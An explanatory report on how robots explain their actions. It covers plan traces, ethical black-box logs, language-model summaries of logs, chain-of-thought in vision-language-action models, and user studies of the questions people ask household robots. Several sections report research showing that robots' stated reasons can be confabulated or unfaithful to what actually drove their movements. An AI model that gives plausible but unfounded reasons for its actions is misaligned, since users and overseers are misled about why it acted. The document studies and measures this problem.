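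Suppose the resident asks, "Why did you go behind my chair instead of in front of it?" Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021), in *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, answer contrastive questions like this by testing the alternative. Call the robot's path A and the one the user expected B. The program first checks whether B breaks any constraint. If it does, the program looks for a permitted path C that is close to B, by minimising

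cost of C + α × (sum of the squared distances between C and B at each moment)

where α sets how much closeness to B matters. If B was permitted, C is simply B. The program then compares the costs of A and C. If A costs less, the robot gives that as the reason. If not, it explains that the planner would have needed a different starting point. This kind of planner improves a first guess little by little, and it can settle on a path that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

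Brandão and colleagues also tested a planner that keeps improving its path until its time runs out. A simulated robot reached for a shelf, and the question was why it had not gone round the left of the table. When they re-ran the planner with more time, it found such a path after about 30 seconds, so the robot's answer was that its 10-second limit had been too short. A resident might find this disappointing, but an engineer would know from it what to change.

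Answers such as "A costs less than B" are faithful to the planner's rules, but they do not describe a comparison the planner made when it chose its path. It may never have evaluated path B until somebody asked about it.

Brandão and colleagues showed four such explanations to 29 roboticists experienced in motion planning. Two answered questions about a path, and two explained why the planner had failed to find one. In one failure, the robot could not reach a water tap. It explained that it could have planned the movement if there had been no limit on how far it moved between successive positions and the target had been 15 centimetres away from the original. Each explanation received a median satisfaction rating of 6 out of 7. The roboticists gave a median of 4 when asked whether the planners they normally used explained failures well.

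Their approval is weak evidence that care home residents would approve too. To ask about path B, a user had to specify a series of exact positions for the robot's body, a method Brandão and colleagues consider unsuitable for non-experts. A care robot would need another program to turn a phrase like "in front of my chair" into a path.

### What the robot has to record

Each type of question needs different information, and engineers have to decide in advance what to keep.

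| Question | What the robot needs in order to answer |
|---|---|
| "Why did you do that?" (Gwendolen) | Past choices of plan, the beliefs and events behind them, and the number of each intention |
| "Why are you doing this?" (Rollin' Justin) | The current plan, with each action's preconditions and effects |
| "What would you do if…?" | A working simulation of the robot and its surroundings |
| "Why this route and not that one?" | The map, constraints, costs, starting guess and time limit that the planner used |

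Justin needs no history to explain what it is doing now. But if the daughter asks five minutes later, and the robot has since made a new plan, it can explain what it was doing only if it kept the old plan.

Looking up a button's answers in the log is demanding because it requires level 4 on the IEEE draft standard's scale for accident investigators, where the log includes reasons. Level 1 requires a device that can replay the situation around the robot before and during an accident, and level 2 requires a time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and motor outputs. From level 3 the log must also follow an open or industry standard, and level 5 adds tools to help investigators visualise it. Winfield and colleagues warn that logging reasons requires access to internal processes that a robot's programming interface does not normally provide. An outside company may therefore be unable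 to add a faithful explanation button to somebody else's robot.

Robot logs had no general standard in 2021, so Winfield, van Maris and colleagues drafted one in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022). An ethical black box is a robot's equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. An earlier proposal, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017), had left open what the box should record, how often, over what period, and how to protect people's privacy. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) suggested that the box for Pepper, a humanoid robot, should record data including motor commands, joint positions and high-level decisions. The 2022 draft defines a file format based on such suggestions.

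That format records each decision as a four-digit code and a reason in words. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot turns left, and the record gives the code 0020 and the reason "obstacle detected". The record also contains the readings from the robot's eight infrared sensors, two of which are higher than the rest, so an investigator can check the stated reason against the sensor data.

The draft also leaves gaps that affect an explanation button. Both the decision and its reason are optional, so a box could meet the standard and contain neither. By default, the box might save motor and short-range sensor data every two seconds and a camera image at most every ten seconds, so a visitor's bag that blocked a doorway for five seconds might not appear in any image. When the box is full, new records overwrite the oldest. One record every two seconds makes 43,200 a day, so a robot with little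 storage may have overwritten the reasons for a decision by the time a relative visits at the weekend. Storing more would help the relative, but could also mean keeping more images and sound clips from a resident's bedroom.

Winfield and colleagues also want data to flow only from the robot into the box, so that the box cannot affect how the robot behaves. They list answers to "why did you just do that?" among the box's benefits, but concede in a footnote that the robot's control system would have to read the box to give them, which breaks this rule. Engineers might avoid this with a separate program that reads the box and speaks to the user but sends nothing to the robot's controls.

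Webb, Jirotka and colleagues write in *Human-robot relationships and the development of responsible social robots* that nobody should take a robot's own account at face value, even when it comes from a black box. In their plan for investigating accidents, people weigh the data alongside evidence from witnesses and experts.

### Where these explanations stop

An answer drawn from a plan can describe the plan accurately and still leave out what went wrong. Suppose the robot's camera software mistakes a vase for a glass. The robot fills the vase, carries it to the resident and explains that it picked up the glass to fill it. This explanation matches the plan but doesn't reveal the mistake. If the resident asks a Gwendolen robot why it believed it had a glass, the trace ends at "percept", meaning only that the belief came from perception.

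Stulp and colleagues accept this division. They suggest that a learned network may be the best way for a robot to recognise a spoon, but they want the robot's knowledge of what a spoon is for to be explicit. Justin's explanations also leave out the part of each action that controls the robot's movements, so they could not account for a grip that cracked the glass.

Even an explanation drawn from the plan may leave out why the robot chose one action over another. When several Gwendolen plans apply, the program by default uses the one that comes first in its code. Suppose a robot has a plan for bringing water and another for bringing juice, and both apply when the resident is thirsty. "I brought water because you were thirsty" is true, but it doesn't mention the order of the plans, which is why the robot brought water instead of juice. Similarly, Justin's links can show why the robot needs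 a glass, but not why it took one from the cupboard instead of the dishwasher.

To find out, the resident would have to ask why the robot did not bring juice. Koeman and colleagues left such "why not" questions for later work. These questions are harder because the trace does not record actions that never happened. The cause may also be an earlier step that failed, and the prototype's explanations do not account for whether earlier steps succeeded. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) has since extended an earlier method so that BDI programs can answer "why did you do X instead of F?" The answers are significantly shorter than full explanations.

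None of this shows whether people in homes find the answers useful. Koeman and colleagues showed the developers of a program that guides a drone around oil rigs some sample explanations from it. The developers thought these would help the drone's expert operators, but Koeman and colleagues did not formally evaluate them with users. Stulp and colleagues present Justin's button as a proof of concept and report no user study. Winikoff tested explanations with people and found some evidence that they preferred the contrastive ones. But explaining had no clear benefit overall, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none, so engineers who have a complete and accurate trace still have to decide how much of it to leave out.

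## Whether explanations from learned and language-model robots are true

Suppose a VLA model controls the robot that brings the woman her lunch. The robot stops for eight seconds halfway across the room, and she asks why. A Gwendolen robot could look up the plan it was following and the belief that triggered it, but a VLA model has no such plan or belief to look up.

DeepThinkVLA, a research model used in several of the experiments below, has 2.9 billion numerical weights. It takes in an instruction and two camera pictures, one of them from the robot's wrist, and produces the next ten movements of the arm. Each movement is seven numbers: three to shift the hand, three to turn it and one for the gripper. Then it takes new pictures and starts again. The numbers that halt the arm look the same whether the cause was a dog, a shadow or a habit picked up in training. VLA models learn largely by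 imitating recorded demonstrations, so nobody wrote a rule about dogs that the robot could give as its reason.

The robot's makers can still give the woman a fluent answer in four ways. A language model can summarise the robot's logs, the VLA model can write out some reasoning before the robot moves, a second model can describe the behaviour afterwards, or a program can calculate an answer from the values that drive the robot's choices.

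### Answers from the logs

Sobrín-Hidalgo and colleagues proposed a system for robots whose software reports its own operation in text messages. According to *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025), the system keeps the messages in a database that a program can search by meaning. When a user asks a question, the program finds the relevant messages and a language model summarises them.

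A language model will usually write an answer whether or not the relevant log message exists. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that without the right logs, its answers may be only plausible-sounding phrases unrelated to what the robot did. Suppose a man asks why his tea took so long, and the log holds only the times when the robot left and arrived. The model might answer "There was a chair in my way" because chairs are often in the way. That answer is a confabulation even if there was a chair, because the model did not base it on anything in the log.

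In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) measured how often such answers are wrong. They used a TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, in a studio flat, where it fetched things, carried messages, asked people for help and recommended pizzas. The researchers knew the right answers because they had caused the problems themselves, by leaving the robot plugged into its charger, putting obstacles in its path or cutting the time it had to finish a sentence. They tested 20 situations, each with three versions of the task and three versions of the question, which gave 180 answers for each method. Three of the researchers then marked the answers without knowing which method had produced them.

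| Method | Named the real cause | Included something false | Real cause and nothing false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language model reads all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% |
| Five specialised explainers all answer, and a language model merges the answers | 92% | 32% | 67% |
| HEXAR: a program picks one of the five explainers | 97% | 7% | 93% |

The single language model works much like Sobrín-Hidalgo's system. HEXAR has a separate explainer for each part of the robot. For example, the speech explainer has a fixed sentence for running out of time, while the explainer for asking people for help uses a causal model. When the robot was on its charger, HEXAR correctly answered that charging had disabled its navigation. The merged answer gave the same cause but wrongly added that the plan had left out a trip to the kitchen for the coffee.

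All the methods used the same fairly small language model, which runs on a home computer's graphics card. A stronger model might narrow the gap, but it could not recover a cause that nobody had logged. Even HEXAR's 7 per cent would matter in a home. A resident who asked ten questions a day as hard as those in the test would hear something false about every day and a half.

One of HEXAR's failures was fairly harmless because the robot's answer, though unhelpful, did not mislead the user. The user asked why the robot had not gone to the living room, which its plan had left out. The program picked the navigation explainer instead of the planning one, and the robot replied that it did not have enough information to answer.

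A language model has to find the right part of a record before it can summarise it. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* offers its collection of users' questions as a benchmark for this kind of program, and the follow-up, *Neurosymbolic Explanation Selection in Robotics* (2026), used 180 questions about six plans to test how well several programs match a question to the relevant steps of a plan. Programs were given an F1 score, which is 1 if a program finds every relevant step and nothing else. A language model scored 0.91, a method that compares meanings and needs less computation scored 0.62, and a program that looked for matching keywords scored 0.02. In a preliminary study, 30 people tended to prefer the language model's combined explanations to raw logs. F1 measures only whether a program finds the right steps, so a program with a high score can still write a false explanation.

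These robots had task planners and separate programs for separate jobs, so their records contained causes or at least strong clues. The log of a pure VLA model contains pictures and movements. A language model that summarises this log can report that the robot stopped at 12.41 and that a dog was in the picture, but any claim that the robot stopped because of the dog would be a guess.

### Reasoning written before the robot moves

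Some VLA models write a short text before each set of movements, a technique called embodied chain of thought. When told to turn on a stove, DeepThinkVLA writes that the stove is on the right of the table and that its knob needs turning. It then uses this text, the images and the instruction to produce movements. An explanation button could read the text aloud. This seems better than a summary written later, because the model wrote the text before moving and used it to produce the movement.

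The way engineers train these models gives some reason for doubt. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the model learns to reduce a weighted sum of two errors:

total error = *a* × (error in the text) + *b* × (error in the movements)

The model learns to write like the example texts and to move like the example movements. Neither part of this training directly penalises a movement that contradicts the text. *Do What You Say* calls the mismatch between the written plan and the results of the robot's movements the "Embodied Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Gap".

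Researchers can test for this gap by changing the text and seeing whether the robot moves differently. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, using DeepThinkVLA on ten simulated tabletop tasks. They swapped object names in the instruction, in the model's own text or in both, so that "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 attempts under each condition.

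| Instruction | Text written before moving | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object | 76.5% |
| Wrong object | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object | Correct text put in by the researchers | 59.3% |

The last two rows differ only in the text, and the correct text raised success by 47.8 percentage points, so the text does influence the arm. But a button that reads the text aloud would often have misled listeners in the second row. In about three-quarters of those attempts, the robot did the task it had been given while its text named the wrong object, so a listener would have heard about cream cheese while the robot turned on the stove.

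Before the test, Trinh and colleagues predicted that correct text would bring success back to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it fell 38 points short. On three other sets of tasks, where the scene determined more of what the robot had to do, the wrong text lowered success by only 3 to 6 points. The experiment was a simulation, and the method of inserting text slightly changed the format of the model's input, which may have altered the size of these effects.

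Trinh and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, Zawalski and colleagues used human feedback to rewrite a robot's faulty reasoning, and its success rate on its hardest tasks rose from 32 to 80 per cent. This is encouraging for explanation buttons, because a person who hears a bad reason could correct it and so change what the robot does.

Other parts of the text seem to have much less influence. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, also used DeepThinkVLA. They trained a second model to predict, as the text was being written, whether it would turn out correct, and to steer it towards better wording. As judged by a separate AI model, correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, and correct statements about what to do next from 68.8 to 85.9 per cent. Yet over 1,509 simulated attempts, the robot was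 hardly any better at its tasks. In one case the text described the gripper as holding the cream cheese when it was still approaching it, and correcting this made little difference to the movements.

The two experiments suggest that the object names in DeepThinkVLA's text help to steer the arm, while its remarks about progress have less effect on its movement. This reading is tentative because the tasks and methods differed. If it is right, "I was reaching for the blue cup" deserves more trust than "I moved because I had hold of it", even though the robot says both in the same way.

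A result for one model does not carry over to another. Karnik and colleagues reduced the collision rate of Alpamayo 1.5, a model that drives simulated cars, by 30.4 per cent on a set of difficult drives by steering its text. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of another model, GraspVLA, in which researchers gave it an instruction for one task and reasoning for a different one. It completed the task described in the reasoning in 94 per cent of trials and never completed the one in the instruction. A manufacturer would have to run such a test on its own robot, and probably repeat it after every major update.

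*Fast ECoT* (2025) describes a way to test this without writing false text. The researchers interrupt the model after *i* of its *N* reasoning steps and make it act at once. They then compare the movement with the one it makes after all the steps:

dependence on the remaining reasoning = distance between (movement after *i* steps) and (movement after *N* steps)

If the distance is near zero, the remaining reasoning steps made no difference. In the test, the distance was notably low when the model had written no reasoning, so it was already going to make much the same movement. This is probably because its developers started from an older model that acted without reasoning. A large distance shows that the remaining steps affected the movement, but not that they were true.

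### When the action comes first

Engineers may have good reasons to put the text after the action. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared both orders in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*. In the usual order, where the model reasons before acting, the text had a large effect. Replacing it with incorrect reasoning, while leaving the pictures alone, cut the model's score for choosing where to go from 72.14 to 11.84 per cent. They then trained models to act first and explain afterwards. In both driving and robot manipulation, these models did better than those that reasoned first and those with no reasoning text.

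An explanation that the model writes after choosing an action cannot have caused the action, but it may still be true, because the same network processed the same images. If a dog made the robot stop, the model may well write "dog". But researchers can no longer test the explanation by editing it and seeing whether the action changes, because the action has already happened. A company that wants the most capable robot could therefore end up with explanations that are harder to verify but sound the same to customers.

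Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves the robot's performance whether or not it is faithful. They compared an Alpamayo driving model before and after further reward-based training. In 200 samples, the model's paths often improved even when a human judge found that its reasoning had stayed the same or got worse.

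They then checked each text for consistency at five points. The description of the scene must match the picture, the justification must follow from the description, the chosen manoeuvre must follow from the justification, and the car's path must fit both the manoeuvre and the justification. A text passes only if it meets all five conditions. On about 20,000 German driving scenes, 27.7 per cent of an initial model's texts passed. Training that rewarded only accurate paths raised this to 43.4 per cent, and training that also rewarded consistency raised it to 61.4 per cent.

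Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful text would pass every check, but they make clear that a text can pass every check without being faithful. A model can write a perfectly consistent story while calculating its path in some other way. Training for consistency could therefore produce better stories that are no more faithful, and a listener would find the false ones harder to spot.

Language models without bodies have the same problem. Foutter and colleagues recount that researchers altered the models' written reasoning or made them answer early, and found that a plausible rationale need not reflect how the model reached its answer. Later work found unfaithful reasoning in ordinary use too, and found that many of the tests were poor at identifying causes. An exception is tasks that a model cannot solve without writing out its reasoning. Trinh and colleagues report an experiment by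 Emmons and colleagues in which forcing a wrong step into the text on such tasks changed the final answer. This helps to explain the robot results, because a robot that can pick up a cup from the picture alone does not need its text in this way and can succeed even when the text is wrong.

### A second model that describes what happened

A separate model can observe a robot and explain its behaviour, and Love and colleagues describe two examples. REFLECT combines the robot's plan with sound recordings and a description of the objects in view, and a language model uses the result to explain failures. RONAR does much the same with the plan, the scene and the positions of the robot's joints.

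A language model can be good at explaining why something went wrong in the world around the robot. If a cupboard door did not open and the pictures show a child lock, "the cupboard was locked" is probably true, and anyone can check. The model's explanation of why the robot chose that cupboard is less reliable. If the robot has a readable plan, the model may find the reason there. If it has only the pictures and movements from a VLA model, it has to infer the reason, much as a visitor would. Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026) raise this concern about social robots, which now give generic justifications for behaviour produced by models trained on vast and opaque collections of data.

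The robot's answer should therefore make clear where it comes from. "I stopped because I saw the dog" sounds like a report from the program that stopped the robot. If a second model wrote the answer afterwards from the pictures, "There was a dog in front of me, which may be why I stopped" is more accurate.

### Numbers taken from the robot's own choices

Many robots that learn from rewards estimate an action value, usually written *Q*, for each possible action. This is the total future reward the robot can expect if it takes that action. A program can read these values directly, and the robot uses them to choose its actions.

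Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable robotic systems*, convert action values into something a user can follow, an estimated probability of success. Their method starts from the fact that such robots discount later rewards. If the robot receives a reward *R* on finishing the task, and each step before that multiplies its worth by a factor γ (0.9 in their tests), then an action *n* steps from the reward has a value of roughly

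*Q* ≈ *R* × γⁿ

A program can work backwards from *Q* to estimate the distance *n*. Cruz and colleagues then rescale the result:

estimated probability of success = (1 − σ) × (½ × log₁₀(*Q*/*R*) + 1)

Here σ stands for how unpredictable the robot's movements are. The program sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The robot could then say that going left gives it a 73.6 per cent chance of reaching its goal.

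Cruz and colleagues chose the ½ and the 1 to make the curve resemble the results of two other methods, rather than deriving them from probability theory. The first method divides the number of times an action was part of a successful attempt by the number of times the robot took it. This needs a lot of memory and includes the clumsy attempts from early in training. The second learns a separate table of success estimates alongside the action values. In their simulations, which included a humanoid robot finding its way through six rooms and an arm sorting six objects, the methods gave similar figures.

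The formula can understate the chance of success on longer errands because it treats distance as risk. For a robot that never fails (*R* = 1 and σ = 0), the estimate is 95 per cent two steps from the reward, where *Q* is 0.81, and 77 per cent ten steps away. Twenty steps away, *Q* is about 0.12 and the robot would announce a 54 per cent chance of success on an errand that it always completes. In the six-room test the goal was only a few moves from the start, so this error would hardly have shown. The formula is also undefined when *Q* is negative, which may happen when the robot expects a penalty.

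The number does preserve the ranking of actions, at least while the estimates stay between 0 and 1. If the robot reports a higher figure for left than for right, its own values did favour left. Cruz and colleagues' navigating robot still sometimes picks a lower-valued action, because it chooses partly at random. The separate table is less faithful in this respect, since the robot chooses by its action values and uses the table only to explain. The table and the action values could disagree, and the robot would then be describing a preference that had not guided it.

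The woman cannot tell from any of these figures why left was better. A dog on the right, a narrow doorway or a faulty map could each explain an 85 per cent chance on the left and 38 per cent on the right. A VLA model that learned only by imitation has no action values to convert into such figures.

### Taking the dog away

A more direct way to check a stated reason is to remove the thing the robot cites and see whether the robot still acts the same way. Trinh and colleagues instead edited the text to find out whether it controlled the arm. Removing the cited thing tests whether it affected the robot's action, so this method works even for an explanation written afterwards.

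In a hypothetical case, a home robot stops 100 times and says each time that it stopped because of a dog. Its makers erase the dog from the saved pictures and run the same VLA model on the edited versions. The model still outputs a stop command in 60 cases, so the dog was necessary for the stop in only 40.

Suppose that in 25 of the other 60, a stair gate also blocked the way, and the robot drives on when the engineers erase both the gate and the dog. Either obstacle would have stopped the robot, so "because of the dog" was incomplete but not simply wrong. In the remaining 35, the robot still stops with both gone. Something else is stopping it, perhaps a dark rug that it mistakes for a hole, and the explanation has obscured a fault that needs fixing.

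Even the 40 may be too high, because some VLA models choose actions partly at random and a clumsily edited picture can change what a model does. The engineers should also replay the original pictures, and erase something irrelevant of about the same size, such as a cushion. If erasing the cushion sets the robot moving in 8 of the 100 cases, about 8 of the 40 may have nothing to do with the dog.

Foutter and colleagues instead tested the effect of adding hazards. They had an image model paint a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, into 66 German driving scenes. Another AI model judged whether the text and the planned path each responded properly. With the model the researchers had trained for consistency, the path responded properly in 31.8 per cent of scenes, but both the path and the text did so in only 7.6 per cent. In roughly three-quarters of the scenes where the path was right,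 the text did not give the right reason. With Alpamayo 1.5, both responded properly in 4.6 per cent of scenes. The difference between the models is about five scenes against three, which is weak evidence about which is better. The painted images were also unlike anything in the models' training, and the researchers treat the figures as a rough indication.

User studies seldom include such a check. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) looked at eight studies of how people and robots understand each other's beliefs and intentions. By its criteria, all eight assessed whether people found the robot's explanations believable, and none examined whether the explanations matched the robot's internal reasoning. Eight studies from one part of the field are a small sample, but participants in such studies can report only how an explanation sounded,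 so they would rate a well-worded confabulation as highly as a true explanation.

### What a robot can honestly say

An honest robot has to distinguish what it recorded from what it inferred and say when it has no reason to give, but it does not have to be able to explain everything. These invented sentences show how such a robot might sound.

| Source of the answer | A sentence it can support | A sentence that claims too much |
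|---|---|---|
| An explicit plan and its trace | "I went to charge because my battery was at 12 per cent." | "I went to charge because you had finished eating." |
| A language model reading logs | "My log shows I was plugged in until three, so I could not drive." | "I expect somebody left a chair in the way." |
| Text written before moving, in a model whose makers have tested it | "I was reaching for the blue cup. I can't say why I came from the left." | "I came from the left so as not to startle you." |
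| A description written afterwards | "I stopped, and there was a dog in front of me. That may be why." | "I stopped because I was worried about the dog." |
| Action values | "I rated the left-hand way higher. I can't tell what put me off the other one." | "I went left because the hall was blocked." |
| Nothing relevant | "I arrived ten minutes late. I have no record of why." | "I was held up." |

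How sure a robot sounds should depend on how well its earlier explanations did in tests. A language model can write "I am certain" as easily as "perhaps", so its wording is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true. In the invented case, the makers know that the dog made the difference in at most 40 stops out of 100. Their robot should not say "because of the dog", or even "probably because of the dog". It could fairly say, "There was a dog in front of me, but I often stop for other reasons."

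The woman with the soup may not want to hear percentages, and a robot that qualifies every remark would soon be tiresome. A short answer can also be honest: "I stopped for eight seconds. I don't know why. I've kept the pictures, and your carer can send them to the people who made me."

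## What people ask household robots, and when they want an answer

A truthful explanation of why a robot acted is little help to a resident who only wants to know whether it turned off the oven. To find out what people would ask, Wachowiak and colleagues recruited 100 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant watched four or five short videos of robots doing household jobs, such as folding clothes or making tea, and read two written reports of what a robot had done while its owner was out. The researchers drew these from 22 scenarios, 15 on video and 7 in writing.

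After each scenario, participants wrote two questions about the robot's behaviour and two more that such a robot should be able to answer. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how important it was that a robot could answer each question. The researchers removed 144 entries, mostly commands phrased as questions, such as a request to clean the fridge, and sorted the remaining 1,893 questions into 12 categories.

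| Subject of the question | Share | For example, people asked |
|---|---|---|
| Details of what the robot did | 21.4% | whether it had switched off the washing machine |
| What it can do | 12.6% | whether it could work faster |
| How well it did | 10.7% | whether the food was safe to eat |
| Why it did something | 9.8% | why it had put the eggs in the fridge |
| The state of the home | 8.1% | what there was to make a meal with |
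| Time | 6.5% | how long the tidying had taken |
| How it knew something | 6.4% | how it told clean dishes from dirty ones |
| Its beliefs, feelings and opinions | 6.2% | whether it had enjoyed the task |
| What could go wrong | 6.1% | what would happen if it dropped some clothing |
| How it decided | 5.4% | how it had picked the food for a lunchbox |
| What it will do next | 4.3% | whether it would dry the dishes |
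| How it works | 2.7% | whether it needed charging |

One researcher sorted all the questions, building up the categories from the questions themselves. To check the result, a second person sorted 96 of them again, eight from each category, and the two agreed on 79 per cent. With 12 categories of equal size, two people sorting at random would agree about 8 per cent of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

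kappa = (0.79 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08) ≈ 0.77

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The categories are therefore reliable enough to show the broad picture, but a difference of about one percentage point between two categories' shares means little. Some questions fit more than one category. For example, one participant asked whether the robot could say if the household was low on forks, which might be a question about the robot's abilities or about how many forks there were.

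Participants rated questions about what could go wrong as the most important, at 4.01 on average. Why-questions averaged 3.58, and only questions about the robot's beliefs, feelings and opinions scored lower, at 3.53. These averages come from a statistical model that accounts for some people rating everything higher or lower than others do. The 0.43-point gap between questions about what could go wrong and why-questions is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. It is less than the standard deviation in participants' general rating levels, which was 0.58.

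### What a "why" button would miss

A button that answered only "why did you do that?" would cover about one in ten of these questions. Adding questions about how the robot knew or decided something raises the share to just over one in five. Many of the most common questions are about what the robot did, and the robot can answer them without giving reasons. It could use the same execution trace that it uses to explain its actions, so engineers who have already built a "why" button could add "what have you done today?" with fairly little extra work.

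The questions people rated most important are harder to answer. About two-thirds of the questions about what could go wrong were "what if" questions, which need a simulation or some other way to predict the robot's behaviour. The ratings give makers some reason to consider the "what would you do if…?" function in the IEEE draft standard, even for a robot without a "why" button.

However, the choice of scenarios may have made why-questions look less important than they are. The videos came from public demonstrations, and only a few of the written reports included a failure, such as a broken plate. Someone who watches a robot fold a shirt properly has little reason to ask why it did so. Wachowiak and colleagues would like to add videos of errors and broken social norms.

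Participants' experience with robots also affected what they asked. The 76 who rated theirs at 3 or lower on a seven-point scale asked about details of what the robot did in 23.3 per cent of their questions, compared with 15.7 per cent for the other 24. They also asked more about the state of the home (9.8 per cent compared with 3.1 per cent). The more experienced group asked more about possible problems and how the robot made decisions. If most care home residents are new to robots, they may want plain facts more often than reasons, but this comparison is a weak basis for design because the more experienced group had only 24 people.

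The way people learned about the robot's work made a larger difference. Details of what it did made up 36 per cent of their questions after a written report and 16 per cent after a video. A daughter who checks in the evening what her father's robot has done is much like the people who read the reports, while her father, who watched it work, may have different questions.

### Surprise and failure

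People seem to want reasons more when a robot does something they did not expect. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, give the example of a user who asks a robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the cups, but it first goes to the dishwasher and opens it. The researchers described six such kitchen tasks, each with an action likely to be unexpected, to 33 students, researchers and academic staff. Most responded to only some of the six. For each task they responded to, participants rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they would like an explanation.

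Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.3. Odds are the number of people who want one divided by the number who do not, so odds of 3 mean that three people in four want one. The fitted equation is

odds of wanting an explanation = 0.22 × 3.30^(surprise rating)

If the researchers entered the ratings as 1 to 5, the equation gives a 42 per cent chance that someone who is not at all surprised wants an explanation. The chance rises to 71 per cent at a rating of 2, 89 per cent at 3 and 99 per cent at 5. The multiplier has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.93 to 5.62. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the analysis appears to treat the 120 responses as independent, although they came from only 33 people.

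Wang and colleagues used this finding to design a robot that explains an action without being asked if the action is likely to surprise the user. For each action, the robot keeps a list of actions the user would expect next. Engineers can fill in the lists beforehand with actions that often go together, such as opening a door and moving through it, or with steps that the user's order implies. If the robot's next action is not on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list so that it does not explain the same step again. Each user can have separate lists, because someone who did not hear the request to clean the kitchen may be puzzled when the robot goes there.

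In the lunch example, "drive to the charger" would probably not be on the list of actions that follow "set down the plate", so the robot would mention its low battery the first time it left. It would not do so the next time, even if the woman had forgotten the explanation or slept through it. The lists also contain only pairs of actions. If the robot began unloading the dishwasher at three in the morning, each step could follow the one before as expected, and the robot would say nothing. Wang and colleagues ran the method in a simulated household but have not tested whether its predictions match what surprises people.

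A failure is one kind of surprise, and gestures alone do not seem to explain it well enough. Han and Yanco (2020), in *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures*, analysed an online experiment in which 372 people watched a robot fail to hand over a cup. The cup was slightly out of reach, but the participants did not know this. The robot did nothing, looked at the cup, or looked at it and repeatedly moved its arm towards it. It did each of these with and without shaking its head, which made six versions. (*The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations*, a fuller report of the experiment, counts 366 participants.)

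People wanted an explanation in all six versions. Many took the head shake for disobedience and did not understand the purpose of the arm movements. When Han and Yanco asked why the robot should explain, 98 people said it had not done what they expected. Another 82 wanted to know whether it could and would do the task correctly, 43 wanted to solve the robot's problem or have someone else solve it, and 21 wanted to correct something they had done themselves. An explanation would have helped, since anyone who knew the cup was out of reach could have pushed it closer.

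Han and Yanco could not show that people want fewer explanations when a handover succeeds, because the robot failed in every version. *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024) covers both successes and failures. Its 186 participants watched 16 videos of seven types of situation and indicated whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards. The options included explaining why it had acted as it did, apologising and asking for help. Four of the videos show successes, and the others include a failed grasp, a broken wrist, a poor choice of path, uncertainty about a location and breaches of social norms (Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses*, 2024). Explaining why was among the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except when the robot behaved normally and succeeded.

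This helps explain why "why" questions ranked so low in the later collection. Most of its scenarios showed robots working without obvious trouble, when people have the least need for reasons. An explanation button might go unused for most of a week and still matter a great deal when the robot does something unexpected, such as leaving with the cutlery.

People may also want different explanations for failures than for merely odd behaviour. Participants in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) wanted to repair or reprogram a robot that had failed, but when its behaviour was only unexpected, they wanted to understand how it had interpreted the situation. The woman at lunch may want to know only that the robot is coming back, but if it has stopped in the doorway with a wheel caught on the rug, she needs to know what to move.

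### Circumstances or goals

Wang and colleagues also asked participants to rate six explanations of each unexpected action on a scale from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful). The example sentences below are invented to fit the cups and the dishwasher.

| Content of the explanation | Average rating | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The action | 1.53 | "I am going to the dishwasher." |
| The overall goal | 1.59 | "I am clearing away the cups." |
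| Many of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 | "I am going to open the dishwasher, drive to the table, pick up a cup, come back and put it in." |
| Many of its current beliefs | 3.88 | "The cups are on the table, my hand is empty, the dishwasher is closed and I cannot open it while holding things." |
| The relevant circumstances and an unnecessary further step | 4.06 | "The dishwasher is closed and I cannot open it while holding cups, so I am opening it first. Then I will drive to the table." |
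| The relevant circumstances | 4.38 | "The dishwasher is closed and I cannot open it while holding cups, so I am opening it first." |

The overall goal scored badly because, in a case like this, the user gave the order and already knows the goal. Participants also saw all six explanations together, so a bare goal may have looked worse beside fuller answers than it would have alone.

Participants gave relevant circumstances a high rating, but they could not check whether an explanation was true. This is a risk because people find specific answers most useful, and a specific made-up reason sounds better than a truthful answer that the robot has no record of why it acted.

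In *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, Kaptein (2020) found that people preferred explanations based on a robot's goals to those based on its beliefs about the circumstances. The participants were 19 children aged 8 to 11 at a camp for children with diabetes, and 19 parents. A small humanoid robot described nine things it had done to help a fictional boy called Jimmy and gave two reasons for each. Participants chose the reason that best helped them understand the action. For example, the robot had told Jimmy to take dextrose, a sugar, when his blood sugar was too low. One reason was its goal of teaching him to cope with low blood sugar, and the other was its belief that he did not yet know how to correct it.

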